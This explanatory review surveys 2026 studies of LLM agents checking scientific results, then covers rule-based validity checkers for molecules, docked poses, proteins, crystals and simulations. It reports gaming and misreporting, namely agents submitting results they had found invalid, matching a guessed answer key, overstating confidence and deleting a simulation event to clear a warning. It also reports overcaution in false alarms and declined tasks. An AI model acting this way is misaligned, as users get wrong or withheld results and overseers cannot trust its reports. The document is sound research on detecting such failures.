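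The best setup, a majority vote over three answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, labelled 62.4% correctly and missed 76 of the fatal protocols. Two annotators read the model's reasoning for all 76 and found that 41 never mentioned the broken limit. The other 35 mentioned the problem but played it down, for example by calling a sampling violation "suboptimal".

Human experts did much better, catching at least 92.6% of the violations in each of the twelve categories. Before testing the models, Liu, Gu and colleagues had ranked the categories by how much inference a reader needs to spot the violation. These ranged from fairly explicit violations, such as a sensor on the wrong muscle, to ones that take several steps to work out, such as a signal too weak to stand out from the noise. Models tended to miss violations more often in categories that needed more inference (a rank correlation of 0.81). The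 gap between experts and models averaged 24 percentage points for the six most explicit categories and 50 for the six least explicit.

Liu, Gu and colleagues attribute the misses to scaffold bias, a tendency of models to take a complete, expert-looking procedure as a sign that the experiment is feasible. The radar protocol, for instance, included the metal plate among standard hardware, filtering steps and clinical references. The explanation fits the misses, but the evidence for it is indirect, because a correlation with the difficulty of inference would also appear if models were poor at multi-step physics. Comparing polished and bare versions of the same flawed protocol would be a better test. If the bias is real, it could also affect how models judge tool results, since a silent error arrives in the expected format.

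These models were also prompted to look for faults, an advantage that agents usually lack. An agent halfway through a drug-design task has to think of checking for faults without being told.

### Strange results that agents didn't question

*Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of agents that run scientific software. It gave 14 models 1,078 chemistry tasks drawn from 18 published datasets. The models had 75 tools for jobs such as quantum-chemical calculation, synthesis planning and the analysis of spectra. Programs scored the submitted molecules, energies and protocols from 0 to 1. None of the 14 was a Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 model.

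Tools helped every model. The best, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 with tools and 0.239 without. The weakest, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, scored 0.302 with tools and 0.148 without. But agents often submitted chemically invalid results even when the tools ran without trouble.

In one task, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to turn a patent procedure that used 2,6-dimethylmorpholine into a structured protocol. It typed in a structure for the compound, and a tool returned the formula C₇H₁₅N. That formula has no oxygen, but every morpholine contains oxygen. The tool was working correctly. The agent had typed the structure of a different compound and carried on with it. Checking tool results can therefore also expose the agent's own mistakes.

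In another task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught an absurd number, but only after a crash. A conversion program had placed a small insulin molecule in a simulation box about 65 nanometres wide, when 6.5 would have been enough. The software that prepares the simulation accepted the box, which had a thousand times the intended volume. The error was silent until the simulation ran out of memory, and the agent then divided the dimensions by ten.

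*Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) found similar oversights in CMBAgent, a system of cooperating agents for astrophysics. Fourteen of the tasks were short calculations with CAMB, a program that predicts patterns in the radiation left over from the early universe. Over ten attempts per task, CMBAgent averaged 0.85 out of 1 with access to CAMB's documentation and 0.15 without it. In about 47% of the runs without documentation, the code worked but produced an inaccurate curve.

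Even with the documentation, the agent scored only 0.09 on one task. In most attempts it left out one setting, which made the result wrong by a factor of about 100,000, but the code still ran normally. These short calculations used GPT-4o-mini, now an old and weak model, so a current agent would probably notice more.

Rawat and Flek also gave the system four longer research problems, with five attempts at each. One was to estimate the dark matter halo around the galaxy NGC 3198 from the galaxy's rotation speed. The estimates of the halo's mass ranged from 10^10.0 to 10^12.9 times the mass of the Sun, a spread of about 800-fold. The published value is 10^11.97.

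Three of the five attempts also gave an unphysical concentration, a measure of how tightly the halo's mass is packed towards its centre. The published value is 6.8, with an uncertainty of 2. Two attempts returned less than 2, and one returned about 30, the upper limit of the fit's search range. No attempt flagged these values, though one mentioned stretched contours in a plot, a sign that the data could not separate mass from concentration.

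A concentration of 1.9 is physically possible, so these values are implausible rather than strictly impossible. The value of 30 is suspect for another reason, because it lies at the edge of the range allowed in the fit. An estimate there often means that a wider range would have given a value beyond the limit, so the number partly reflects the choice of limit.

A problem of this kind can also produce a result that looks normal. In another of the four problems, the agent fitted the distances of exploding stars to estimate how fast the universe is expanding. Rawat and Flek point out that these data can't determine the expansion rate without an independent distance measurement, so the estimate just reproduced the range of 50 to 90 that the fit started from. The midpoint of that range is 70, which is close to the accepted value, so an astronomer who saw only the final number would have no reason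 to doubt it. In all four completed attempts, the agent reported the rate as a measurement. The prompt had asked for the rate, which may have made the agent less likely to object.

### When a negative barrier is impossible

Some results look impossible only because the reader has the wrong starting point in mind. A reaction barrier is the energy of the transition state, the highest point on the easiest path from reactants to products, minus the energy at the start. A barrier measured from the energy minimum that the path climbs out of can't be negative, because the transition state can't be lower in energy than that minimum.

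A negative reaction barrier can be correct when an ion reacts with a molecule in a gas. In the SN2 reaction between hydroxide, a negative ion, and fluoromethane, hydroxide attacks the carbon atom as fluoride leaves it. Before they react, the two attract each other and form a loose complex with less energy than they had apart. The energy then rises from the complex to the transition state. If it rises by less than it fell, the transition state has less energy than the separated reactants, so the barrier measured from them is negative. Crucible's reference value for this barrier is −2.7 kcal/mol.

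In Crucible, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning reported −14.0 kcal/mol for an SN2 barrier, although all six of its calculations had finished normally. It had chosen an accurate method, but the mathematical functions it used to describe the electrons did not include diffuse functions, which spread far from the atoms. A negative ion needs diffuse functions because it holds its extra electron loosely. Without them, a calculation tends to put the energy of the lone ion too high, which makes the barrier too low.

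DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same kind of error on the hydroxide reaction, and its reasoning shows why the sign alone is a poor guide. Its energies, in hartrees (the atomic unit of energy, about 627.5 kcal/mol), gave

−215.23585 − (−75.65767 − 139.55791) = −0.02027 hartree ≈ −12.7 kcal/mol.

The agent questioned the minus sign and correctly explained it by the attraction between the ion and the molecule. In effect, it then used this explanation to justify the size of the number too, which was 10 kcal/mol too low. It did not recognise that the missing diffuse functions could matter until it had used up its computing budget.

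A rule that rejected every negative barrier would have caught this error, but it would also have rejected the true value. A better rule is to reject any barrier that puts the transition state below the complex, which is impossible. If the complex lies 13 kcal/mol below the separated reactants, a barrier of −14.0 would fail this check, but −12.7 would pass because it puts the transition state 0.3 kcal/mol above the complex. An agent has to run another calculation to get the energy of the complex, and it needs a better basis set or a reference value to catch the −12.7.

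### Seeing the problem and submitting the value anyway

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an argument for its number, but in other runs agents found decisive evidence against a result and submitted it anyway. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify an unknown compound from its spectra and its molecular formula, which fixes the number of atoms of each element. A tool reported that the agent's preferred structure had a different formula, so that structure could not be the compound. The agent still ranked it first, as the "most plausible real compound", and put a candidate with the right formula second. Only the first candidate counted towards the score.

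Seven of Crucible's design tasks asked for a molecule that can't exist, so the correct answer was to submit nothing. The instructions allowed an empty answer, but agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that a constraint "cannot be satisfied".

GLM-5.3-Flash got closer to the right answer than either of these. Its task was to measure how far a small molecule moves relative to a protein during a simulation. It found neighbouring amino acids more than 140 ångströms apart in some snapshots and 4 ångströms apart in others, because the software had split the protein across the edge of the simulation box. The agent repaired the split and recalculated the movement, which fell from about 2.2 nanometres to at most 0.23. It then submitted the uncorrected values because it guessed that the benchmark's answer came from the uncorrected procedure.

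The agent's choice in that run is partly an artefact of testing, since a working scientist has no hidden answer file. But an agent that tries to match what its user seems to expect could make the same choice.

Newer models can also notice a problem without acting on it. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 203 tasks built on public biological data. In the analysis tasks, some of the traps were in the tools. One tool searched for narrow peaks by default, but the task concerned a chemical mark that covers broad stretches of DNA. The software ran normally and returned a result that looked complete but split the broad regions into fragments.

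In 425 evaluations of tasks with such problems, the agent earned full marks for recognising what was wrong. In 126 of them (29.6%), it earned only half marks for how well its conclusions reflected the problem. The share ranged from 19.4% for Claude Opus 5 to 37.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In these 126 evaluations, the agent recognised the problem but wrote up the result with more confidence than it deserved.

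A model's reasoning can also raise a correct suspicion and then dismiss it. In a Crucible task on predicting reaction yields, GLM-5.3's reasoning raised the possibility that an additive might disable the palladium catalyst, but dismissed it as "speculative", and the model predicted a yield of 80%. The measured yield was 0.5%. About ten reactions in the task had yields below 20%, and only one of the 140 predictions for them came within 10 percentage points of the measurement. The best score on the whole yield task was 0.26, the same as that of a program that always answers 83%.

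Yields of 80% and 0.5% are both possible, but a model that considers a yield of about 80% normal would tend to doubt a predictor that correctly returned 0.5%.

### Alarms on results that were right

In PHYSDOX, the models also flagged 20.9% of the valid protocols as flawed on average. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this rate from 23.2% to 24.9%. Adding the output of a program that tested some of the constraints lowered it to 14.4%, but five of the six models then missed more of the fatal protocols. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, caught 44.8% of them instead of 57.0%. The models may have taken a report that listed no violations as proof that the protocol also met the constraints the program hadn't tested.

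In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) used one agent, the Creator, to write constitutive models, which are mathematical laws that predict the stress in a material from its deformation. The Creator wrote these laws as small neural networks for rubber, brain tissue and pig skin. A second agent, the Inspector, only looked for violations. It read the code and judged it against nine physical constraints. For instance, the stored energy must be zero when the material is undeformed, and it must never be negative.

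The Creator revised anything the Inspector flagged. Tacke and colleagues then tested the laws numerically, over many deformations, to see which obeyed the constraints. The table shows the percentage of approved laws that passed.

| Model running both agents | Creator alone | With Inspector | With Inspector that could run the numerical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90 | 95 | 93 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 60 | 83 |

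The Inspector's rejections look much less reliable than its approvals. Tacke and colleagues checked a random subset of the laws that Claude Opus 4.7 flagged without numerical tests and found that 97% were valid. Only one law in the subset broke a constraint, which implies a sample of roughly 30 to 40.

The 97% is the share of the Inspector's flags that were unjustified, not the share of valid laws it flagged. Other figures in the study allow a rough estimate of the second share. Each run produced three approved laws and about one extra revision caused by a flag, so the Inspector flagged about one law in four, and nearly all of those were valid. Of the laws it approved, 5% were invalid. It therefore flagged about 25% of the valid laws and about 17% of the invalid ones. The 17% rests on a single case, but there is no evidence here that flagged laws were more likely to be invalid than approved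 ones.

The rise from 90% to 95% could also be chance, since it amounts to about six laws out of 120. Kimi K2.5 had a larger gain of 13 points, and 63% of its flags were correct, partly because about half of its own laws were invalid, compared with one in ten of Opus's.

Tacke and colleagues consider Opus's readiness to flag desirable because it errs on the safe side. In their setting it cost only about 25 US cents a run and took a few minutes of extra training, but a false alarm about a laboratory measurement could waste days.

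Many of Opus's unfounded doubts concerned properties that are easy to test. For example, a program can check whether the energy is zero in the undeformed state by evaluating the law once. Most of the false alarms disappeared when the Inspector could run the numerical tests and was told to use them only when unsure. But Opus usually ran only one or two tests, and it was sometimes sure that the law met constraints it actually broke. Kimi ran either all of the tests or none.

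The data-integrity part of DISCERN has the most recent evidence on false alarms. In 79 tasks, agents received real datasets, many with a planted defect such as contaminated measurements or coordinates from the wrong version of the human genome. Eight of the datasets were clean controls with the same instructions, and an agent earned full marks on these only if it accepted the data.

The eight models accepted the clean data in 19 of 64 cases (29.7%). GPT-6 Astra had the highest data-integrity score, 86.1 out of 100, and accepted one of the eight clean datasets. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.3 and accepted five. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.3 but declined to answer more than a third of the tasks, so Huang and colleagues left it out of the ranking.

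With eight controls per model, the difference between one and five could be due to chance, but the overall rate is too low for that. A high score can hide this problem because clean data made up only about a tenth of the tasks, and a model that suspected everything would lose little of its score.

### What a direct test would look like

These findings leave the +3 case open. PHYSDOX and the Inspector study measured how well models find violations in text and code when the prompt tells them to look. DISCERN used damaged data and unsuitable analysis settings. Crucible and the CMBAgent study recorded agents accepting strange outputs from real scientific software, but only in individual runs and a set of five attempts, which aren't enough to estimate a rate. ToolMaze injected results that broke physical laws, but it mixed them with other kinds of nonsense and used simulated tools. Agents also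 accepted some absurd values in the search and calculator tests.

A direct test would need little more than a solubility predictor and a few hundred compounds. The experimenter would first ask the model, outside any task, for the highest possible logS of a solid with a given molar mass and density. In a separate run, the predictor would return +3 during an ordinary request, such as ranking ten compounds for a formulation. The transcript would show whether the agent questioned the value, and the final ranking would show whether the compound stayed at the top. The test would also need runs on the same compounds in which the predictor returned a correct but unusual +0.5, because an agent that rejects both numbers has not recognised the limit.

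## Writing rule-based checks for chemical and physical results

Language models often fail to apply a physical limit to a result even when they can state the limit. A validity checker is a fixed program that tests every result it receives against physical, chemical or logical rules. It covers only the rules that a developer wrote, so the developer has to choose the rules, their order and the threshold for each.

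### The order of the checks

| Step | What the program does | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Units and format | Reads the result and confirms its fields and units | Coordinates in nanometres, read as ångströms |
| Hard limits | Compares each value with a law or definition | Rock that is 180% pore space |
| Internal consistency | Compares values within the result | Fractions that add up to 1.1 |
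| Agreement with the request | Compares the result with what the agent asked for | The mirror image of the requested molecule |
| Validity domain | Compares the input with what the predictor was trained on | A salt, sent to a predictor trained on uncharged compounds |
| Soft limits | Compares the value with the range usually observed | A molecule bent into an unusually strained shape |

The later steps depend on the earlier ones. For example, distance checks are meaningless if the program has the wrong units. A carbon–carbon bond in benzene is about 1.39 ångströms (Å) long, or 0.139 nanometres. A program that mistook nanometres for ångströms would read the bond as 0.139 Å, and every atom would seem to overlap its neighbours.

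If the rule is right, a failure in any of the first four steps means there is a problem with the result or its description. An unfamiliar input or an unusual value is only a reason to look again, so the last two steps should produce warnings.

Each value in a result can pass its own test while the values contradict each other. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, gives an example from AI weather forecasts. Warm air is less dense than cold air, so the average temperature of a layer determines the height over which the pressure drops by a given amount. At an average of 0 °C, the pressure halves over about 5,540 metres, and at −20 °C over about 5,140. A forecast that gave −20 °C and 5,540 metres for the same layer would be wrong, although each number is plausible on its own. Rathkopf points out that such a forecast has too many combinations of variables for anyone to write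 a test for each, so developers have to choose the relations that matter most for their task.

A checker should report a bad measurement, not adjust it. Adjusting a proposed action can be right. *Mímir* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an irrigation agent in which a language model proposes how much water to apply, and fixed code that the model can't change caps the amount at what the soil can still hold after the expected rain. If the soil can hold 120 mm, contains 100 mm and is expected to get 12 mm of rain, the cap is 8 mm, so a proposal of 15 mm is cut to 8 mm. But if a checker cut an impossible logS of +3 to the compound's ceiling of 0.64, it would turn an obvious error into a plausible wrong value.

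### Molecules

RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, runs a set of tests called sanitisation whenever it reads a molecule, unless the programmer turns them off. The most important one checks valence, the number of bonds an atom forms, with a double bond counting as two. RDKit allows carbon a valence of 4, nitrogen 3, oxygen 2 and fluorine 1, while sulphur can have 2, 4 or 6. It raises an error if an atom exceeds its maximum, or if no pattern of single and double bonds fits a ring labelled as aromatic, the type found in benzene.

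A charged atom has the same bond limits as the neutral element with the same number of electrons, so a positively charged nitrogen can form four bonds, like carbon. If a file leaves out the charge, the check wrongly rejects that nitrogen. Blopig, the blog of the Oxford Protein Informatics Group, describes supplier catalogues that omit these charges from real compounds, and gives code that adds them. The same code could hide an error by adding a charge to a nitrogen that has four bonds by mistake.

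The valence test also misses some errors. RDKit sets no maximum for elements missing from its list, such as iron, so a structure with any number of bonds to an iron atom will pass. Some programmers also turn sanitisation off to load an awkward file. According to *sanitization and file parsing* (2025), RDKit may still calculate valences with sanitisation off, because other steps need them, but it doesn't check that they make chemical sense. Code that only checks whether each atom has a valence would then accept a carbon with five bonds.

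A molecule can pass a validity check and still be the wrong compound. In *Crucible*, an agent typed the wrong structure for 2,6-dimethylmorpholine. That structure would pass sanitisation because every atom in it has a normal valence, but comparing its formula with that of the intended compound would catch the mistake.

Two different compounds can also share a formula, as mirror images do. *PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) introduced a checker that converts the requested and returned molecules to InChI, a standard text code for chemical structures, and compares the codes. The codes cover the formula, the bonds, and the three-dimensional arrangement around carbon centres and double bonds. The checker first neutralises charges where it can, because docking software sometimes adds or removes hydrogens unexpectedly. In one of the paper's examples, a predicted molecule was only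 1.9 Å from its experimental position on average but had the wrong arrangement around a double bond, so it was a different compound.

### Docked poses

Docking programs predict the pose, meaning the position and shape, that a small molecule (the ligand) takes in a protein's binding pocket. Researchers usually count a predicted pose as correct if its root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) from the experimental pose is within 2 Å. RMSD is the square root of the average squared distance between the atoms' predicted and experimental positions.

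PoseBusters tests whether a pose is physically possible. These are its main limits in the 2023 paper.

| Test | Limit |
|---|---|
| Bond lengths and angles | At least 0.75 times the lower reference bound and at most 1.25 times the upper one |
| Aromatic rings and carbon–carbon double bonds | All atoms within 0.25 Å of a shared plane |
| Clashes within the ligand | Atoms that are not bonded stay above 0.8 times the lower bound |
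| Strain | Energy at most 100 times the average of 50 relaxed shapes of the same molecule |
| Distance to the protein | More than 0.75 times the sum of the two atoms' van der Waals radii |
| Distance to metal ions and other inorganic partners | More than 0.75 times the sum of the covalent radii |
| Overlap with the protein | Less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume, with radii scaled by 0.8 |

An atom's van der Waals radius measures how close it normally comes to atoms it isn't bonded to, and its covalent radius is half the length of a typical bond. Distance checks for metals need the covalent radius because ligands often bond to metals. A nitrogen bound to zinc is about 2.0 Å away, but their van der Waals radii add up to at least 2.9 Å, so the protein rule would require a distance of 2.2 Å or more and reject a normal bond.

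Buttenschoen and colleagues set the limits by testing them on ligands in experimental crystal structures, almost all of which should pass. The bond limits reject one of the 85 ligands in an older collection and none of the 308 in a newer one. The strain limit rejects one ligand in each collection. A stricter rule on overlap would have rejected good structures, since an earlier survey found clashes in 81 of 305 high-quality experimental complexes.

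This tolerance lets many distorted poses pass. RDKit's reference bounds for a benzene bond are close to 1.39 Å, so the test accepts anything from about 1.04 to 1.75 Å, including a badly wrong length of 1.6 Å.

### One pose, check by check

Suppose an agent asks for a pose of benzamidine in trypsin, a digestive enzyme. Benzamidine is a benzene ring with a small nitrogen-containing group that usually carries a positive charge. Aspartate 189, a negatively charged amino acid at the bottom of trypsin's pocket, attracts that group.

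| Step | Check | Value | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units and format | Average ring bond | 1.39 Å | 1.2 to 1.6 Å | Pass |
| Hard limits | Bonds on the charged nitrogen | 4 | 4 | Pass |
| Hard limits | Longest ring bond | 1.45 Å | 1.75 Å | Pass |
| Hard limits | Ring flatness | 0.06 Å | 0.25 Å | Pass |
| Hard limits | Nearest nitrogen to an aspartate oxygen | 2.80 Å | more than 2.30 Å | Pass |
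| Hard limits | Nearest ring carbon to a protein oxygen | 2.30 Å | more than 2.42 Å | **Fail** |
| Internal consistency | Non-hydrogen atoms in formula and in coordinates | 9 and 9 | Equal | Pass |
| Agreement with the request | Formula after neutralising the charge | C₇H₈N₂ | C₇H₈N₂ | Pass |
| Validity domain | Similar proteins in the training data | Many | At least one | Pass |
| Soft limits | Strain, relative to relaxed shapes | 8 times | 7 times | Warning |

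The distance limits come from radii of 1.70 Å for carbon, 1.55 Å for nitrogen and 1.52 Å for oxygen. The limit for a carbon-oxygen pair is 0.75 × (1.70 + 1.52) ≈ 2.42 Å. The pose fails by about 0.1 Å, and a small shift of the ligand could fix it.

The strain is well below PoseBusters' limit of 100. The warning comes from a stricter cutoff of 7, which other researchers proposed because about 95% of crystal ligands fall below it. The remaining 5% are also real ligands, so 7 is suitable as a soft limit.

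If the file had left out the positive charge, the nitrogen would have failed the valence test, with four bonds against a limit of three. A checker that stopped there would have reported a problem that didn't exist and missed the clash. A better checker runs every check that can still give a meaningful answer and reports all the results.

If the agent runs the docking program again, it may get a pose in which the ligand is flipped end to end. The charged group then points out of the pocket and the plain ring faces the aspartate. The atoms are about 3.5 Å from their true positions, but the bond lengths, flatness, distances and formula can all be perfect, so none of the limits in the table would reject the pose. To catch it, the developer needs a rule specific to trypsin, such as requiring a nitrogen of the charged group to lie within 3.5 Å of an aspartate oxygen. Writing such a rule requires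 knowledge of the target, and the rule would wrongly reject a ligand that binds in a new way.

### How predictors have scored

In 2023, PoseBusters changed the ranking of docking methods. The table gives the percentage of correct poses on the older collection of 85 complexes, many of which were in the machine-learning methods' training data. Gold and AutoDock Vina are conventional programs, and the other three use machine learning.

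| Method | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and physically valid |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | 72 | 47 |
| Gold | 67 | 64 |
| TankBind | 59 | 5.9 |
| AutoDock Vina | 58 | 56 |
| Uni-Mol | 45 | 12 |

DiffDock did best when poses were judged only on position, but it fell behind both conventional programs, Vina and Gold, when poses also had to be chemically and physically possible. On the 308 newer complexes, which none of the machine-learning methods had trained on, Vina got 58% right, Gold 55% and DiffDock 12%. Adjusting the predicted poses with a standard physical energy model repaired many of them, but the conventional programs still did better.

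Newer models predict the protein and the ligand together and, in their developers' own comparisons, have largely solved the validity problem. *Pearl* (2025) reports that its model, also called Pearl, placed 85.1% of the 308 ligands within 2 Å, and 84.7% when the poses also had to be valid. On this combined measure, Boltz-1x scored 74.2% and AlphaFold 3 scored 60.4%. AlphaFold 3's gap with the other two comes partly from the scoring, because it was judged only on its most confident pose, while the others were counted as correct if any of five poses was. On a second benchmark, where all three had five attempts, AlphaFold 3 scored 74.4%, Boltz-1x 74.3% and Pearl 85.2%.

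In an independent test in November 2026, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*) examined 13,396 sets of 25 poses from seven models, including AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2. In 6.2% of the sets, no pose passed PoseBusters. Even where all 25 poses matched the experimental structure, an average of 5.5% of sets had no physically valid pose. An agent that discarded every invalid pose would lose these correct predictions, although a small repair might save some of them.

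### How AlphaFold 3 ranks its own candidates

AlphaFold 3 generates several candidate structures and delivers the one with the highest ranking score. As *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) notes, it applies one ranking rule to the candidates from all its random starting points. AlphaFold 3's documentation gives the score as

0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM + 0.5 × disordered fraction − 100 × clash.

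ipTM is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, in how the molecules fit together, and pTM is its confidence, on the same scale, in the overall shape. The disordered fraction is the share of the protein that has no fixed shape in the structure. The clash term is 1 if a chain has more than 100 clashing atoms or if more than half of its atoms clash.

Rathkopf explains that the formula rewards disorder to counteract AlphaFold 3's tendency to predict compact folds for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. Suppose a compact candidate has an ipTM and pTM of 0.80 and no disorder, for a score of 0.80. A looser one with an ipTM of 0.78, a pTM of 0.76 and 20% disorder scores 0.624 + 0.152 + 0.1 ≈ 0.88, so it ranks higher despite its lower confidence.

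The clash penalty outweighs the other terms, which add up to at most 1.5, but it doesn't replace a checker. A ligand of 30 atoms can't reach 100 clashing atoms, and Rathkopf describes the penalty as one for overlap between polymer chains, such as two proteins. The formula also only ranks candidates, so if they all have serious clashes, the user still gets the highest-ranked one unless other code rejects it.

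AlphaFold 3's developers found that ranking selected more accurate structures when they generated more candidates. For ligands, Broster and colleagues found that ranking helped little. In sets with both right and wrong poses, choosing the pose with the highest ipTM for the ligand succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a random choice. About three quarters of all the sets contained only right poses or only wrong ones, so the choice of pose made no difference in them.

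The spread of the 25 poses was more informative. Broster and colleagues score how tightly the poses cluster. They take the distances from each pose to its three nearest neighbours, cap them at 2 Å, divide by 2 Å, average over the set and subtract the result from 1. The score is 0.85 if every pose's three nearest neighbours are 0.3 Å away, and 0 if no pose has another within 2 Å.

Once invalid poses were removed, this score separated correct top predictions from wrong ones at 0.866, compared with 0.757 for ipTM, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also did better than measures of how closely the protein or ligand resembled the training data, so it can serve as a validity-domain check when that data isn't available. It requires 25 predictions instead of one, and it will be high even for a wrong pose if the model produces that pose all 25 times.

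### Proteins

Many structural biologists use the program MolProbity to check protein geometry. Each amino acid has two main angles of rotation, and most combinations of them would make atoms collide. A plot of the two angles, called a Ramachandran plot, therefore has favoured regions and nearly empty "forbidden" ones. MolProbity's goals are more than 98% of amino acids in the favoured regions and fewer than 0.05% in the forbidden ones.

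The program also counts serious clashes, where non-bonded atoms overlap by at least 0.4 Å, and reports them per 1,000 atoms. Another test uses the backbone to compute where the first side-chain carbon should be and flags deviations above 0.25 Å. Deviations this large often indicate that the backbone or side chain is in the wrong place.

These goals apply to a whole structure, so a single violation is weak evidence of an error. In a protein of 300 amino acids, one outlier is 0.33% of the total, more than six times the goal. Some real proteins strain an amino acid into an unusual angle where they bind or react with other molecules. A checker can return a warning with the outlier's position so that the agent or the user can see whether it matters for the question.

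Checks of protein geometry also can't show whether the protein adopts the predicted shape. A clean helix that AlphaFold 3 wrongly predicts in a disordered stretch can meet every geometric goal.

### Crystals

A checker for inorganic crystals can start with charge balance. Atoms in salts and oxides behave roughly as ions with typical charges, which must add up to zero. In the battery material LiFePO₄, lithium contributes +1, iron +2, phosphorus +5 and the four oxygens −8. If a generator returned LiFePO₅, the iron would need a charge of +4, which is rare, so a checker that allowed iron only +2 or +3 would reject the formula.

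A charge-balance check has to allow atoms of the same element to have different charges. Magnetite, Fe₃O₄, is a common mineral with four oxygens at −2 and three irons, so the average iron charge is +2.67. A program that gives every iron atom the same whole-number charge would wrongly reject it, because magnetite contains one Fe²⁺ for every two Fe³⁺. The check should skip alloys such as Ni₃Al, which have no ions to balance.

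The next check is on distances between atoms. Researchers who test crystal generators often require only that no two atoms are closer than 0.5 Å. This limit catches only extreme errors, since the shortest bond in any stable molecule, that of hydrogen, is 0.74 Å. A limit that depends on the two elements, like the one PoseBusters uses, catches much more. For crystals, the program must also include copies of atoms in neighbouring cells, because an atom near one face may be very close to a copy of one near the opposite face.

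The usual stability test compares a crystal's energy with that of the lowest-energy combination of other known crystals with the same overall composition. The difference, called the energy above the hull, is zero for a stable material. Screening studies often keep materials up to about 0.1 electronvolts per atom. A limit of zero would reject diamond, which lasts indefinitely even though its energy is about 0.02 electronvolts per atom above graphite's. The energies often come from a machine-learning predictor, so the test is only as accurate as the predictor is for that kind of crystal.

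### Simulations and conservation

Physical simulations usually conserve mass, energy or momentum, and a program can test this without knowing the right answer. It subtracts what came out from what went in, then subtracts the change in what the system contains. The remainder is the conservation residual, which the program usually divides by a typical amount to get a relative error.

*WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used such tests on 168 simulation tasks in which agents had to write code to move objects, fluids or cloth. For each task, three to five fixed programs measured violations of specific physical laws and scored each violation against an upper bound. A vision model separately judged whether the video looked right. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall score, at 48.7%, and Claude Opus 5 had 46.7%.

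In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol simulated a chain of colliding billiard balls. The video scored 99.5 out of 100 and the physics 73.7.

| Check | Error |
|---|---|
| Balls pass through each other or the table | 0 |
| Change in total momentum matches the outside forces | 1.0 |
| Each ball moves as its velocity implies | 0.101 |
| Forces between the balls cancel | 0 |

The physical score is the average of four test scores. The published figures are consistent with scores of 0 for momentum, 94.9 for movement and 100 for each of the other two, so a simulation that failed its momentum test completely still got 73.7. PoseBusters handles this better because it calls a pose valid only if it passes every test. The momentum test compares the motion with the forces that the agent's code recorded, so the fault could be in the recorded forces rather than the motion. Either way, a user who relied on those forces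 would be misled.

A simulation can pass a conservation test even when its inputs are wrong. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes an example from simulating the storage of carbon dioxide underground. The request was to inject 2 kg per second for 1,460 days and then stop. Some generated input files set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and didn't stop the injection on time. The mass-balance test passed because the rock held exactly as much as the simulation had injected. Only a comparison with the request exposed the error. The correct total is 2 × 1,460 × 86,400 = 252,288,000 kg, and the workflow now requires the stored mass to match it within 1%.

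In this workflow, a language model interprets the request, writes parts of the input file and proposes repairs, while fixed code calculates the pressures and well settings and runs all the checks that decide acceptance. Before a run, the code checks the file's structure, whether its values are within physical limits, and whether it matches the request. After the run, it checks conservation and ranges, then compares the output with the request. If missing data prevent a check from running, the check returns "incomplete", which blocks acceptance just as a failure does. Otherwise, a skipped test that reports no violations can be mistaken for a pass.

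Taverniers and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the input files for two flow problems. Given only the request, it produced a correctly structured file in 5 of 20 attempts. With documentation and examples, it did so in all 20, but neither setup led to an accepted simulation. When prewritten code also corrected the files and calculated the starting conditions and well settings, the workflow accepted all 20 simulations. The team had developed that code on the same two problems, so the workflow would probably succeed less often on new ones.

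They also planted seven errors in a valid input and turned off the checks that run before the simulation. Four errors stopped the simulator, and the output checks caught a fifth, a porosity of 1.8. The other two went undetected. One was a negative density for the solid rock, which the output checks missed because they covered only the fluid's density. The other gave the sealing layer above the storage zone the same permeability as the storage zone. That value is normal for rock and wrong only for that layer, so the program can't detect the error without the request.

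Taverniers and colleagues compared this with a language-model critic that read the inputs for contradictions the fixed checks didn't cover. The critic found all 12 planted contradictions but approved only 1 of 12 valid inputs and sent the other 11 to a human. In a separate test, the fixed checks on outputs caught all 15 violations and did not flag the one valid case. That test fed values directly to the checking functions, so it measured only the rules, not the whole pipeline. Still, the contrast suggests using the contradictions a model flags to find rules worth writing, and letting code decide what passes.

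### When a limit rejects a true result

A soft limit rejects some correct but unusual results by design. A limit that 95% of real cases meet flags one correct result in twenty. With 20 such limits, all independent, 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of correct results would break at least one. A developer can avoid this by running the whole set on known good results and counting how many fail at least one test, as Buttenschoen and colleagues did test by test with crystal ligands.

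Rathkopf objects to a more general version of the same mistake, a proposed filter that discards generative-model outputs unlike the training data. In tests on artificial data, the filter removed 95% of such outputs while keeping most of the rest. Rathkopf argues that in science an output between known patterns may be an error or something new, and the filter can't distinguish the two. Resemblance to past data is the wrong standard for a hard limit, because the data are only a sample of what exists and some famous outliers turned out to be real. A lack of resemblance can still be a reason for a warning.

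### Passing without being right

When a program or an agent searches for results that pass a check, passing becomes part of its goal, and the easiest way to pass can be to do nothing. In another WorldSolver task, moving air was supposed to spin a turbine. GPT-5.6 Sol's turbine barely moved, but the result got a perfect physical score because both sides of each balance were close to zero and therefore agreed. This was probably not deliberate, since the agents couldn't see which laws the researchers tested, but a system that learned from those scores would be rewarded for producing more still turbines.

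The same thing happened while Taverniers and colleagues were developing their workflow. The model rewrote an input file to get rid of a warning about an event and removed the event that started the calculation. The simulator then finished without taking a single step. The workflow now limits repairs to a named part of the file and checks that the required contents are still there.

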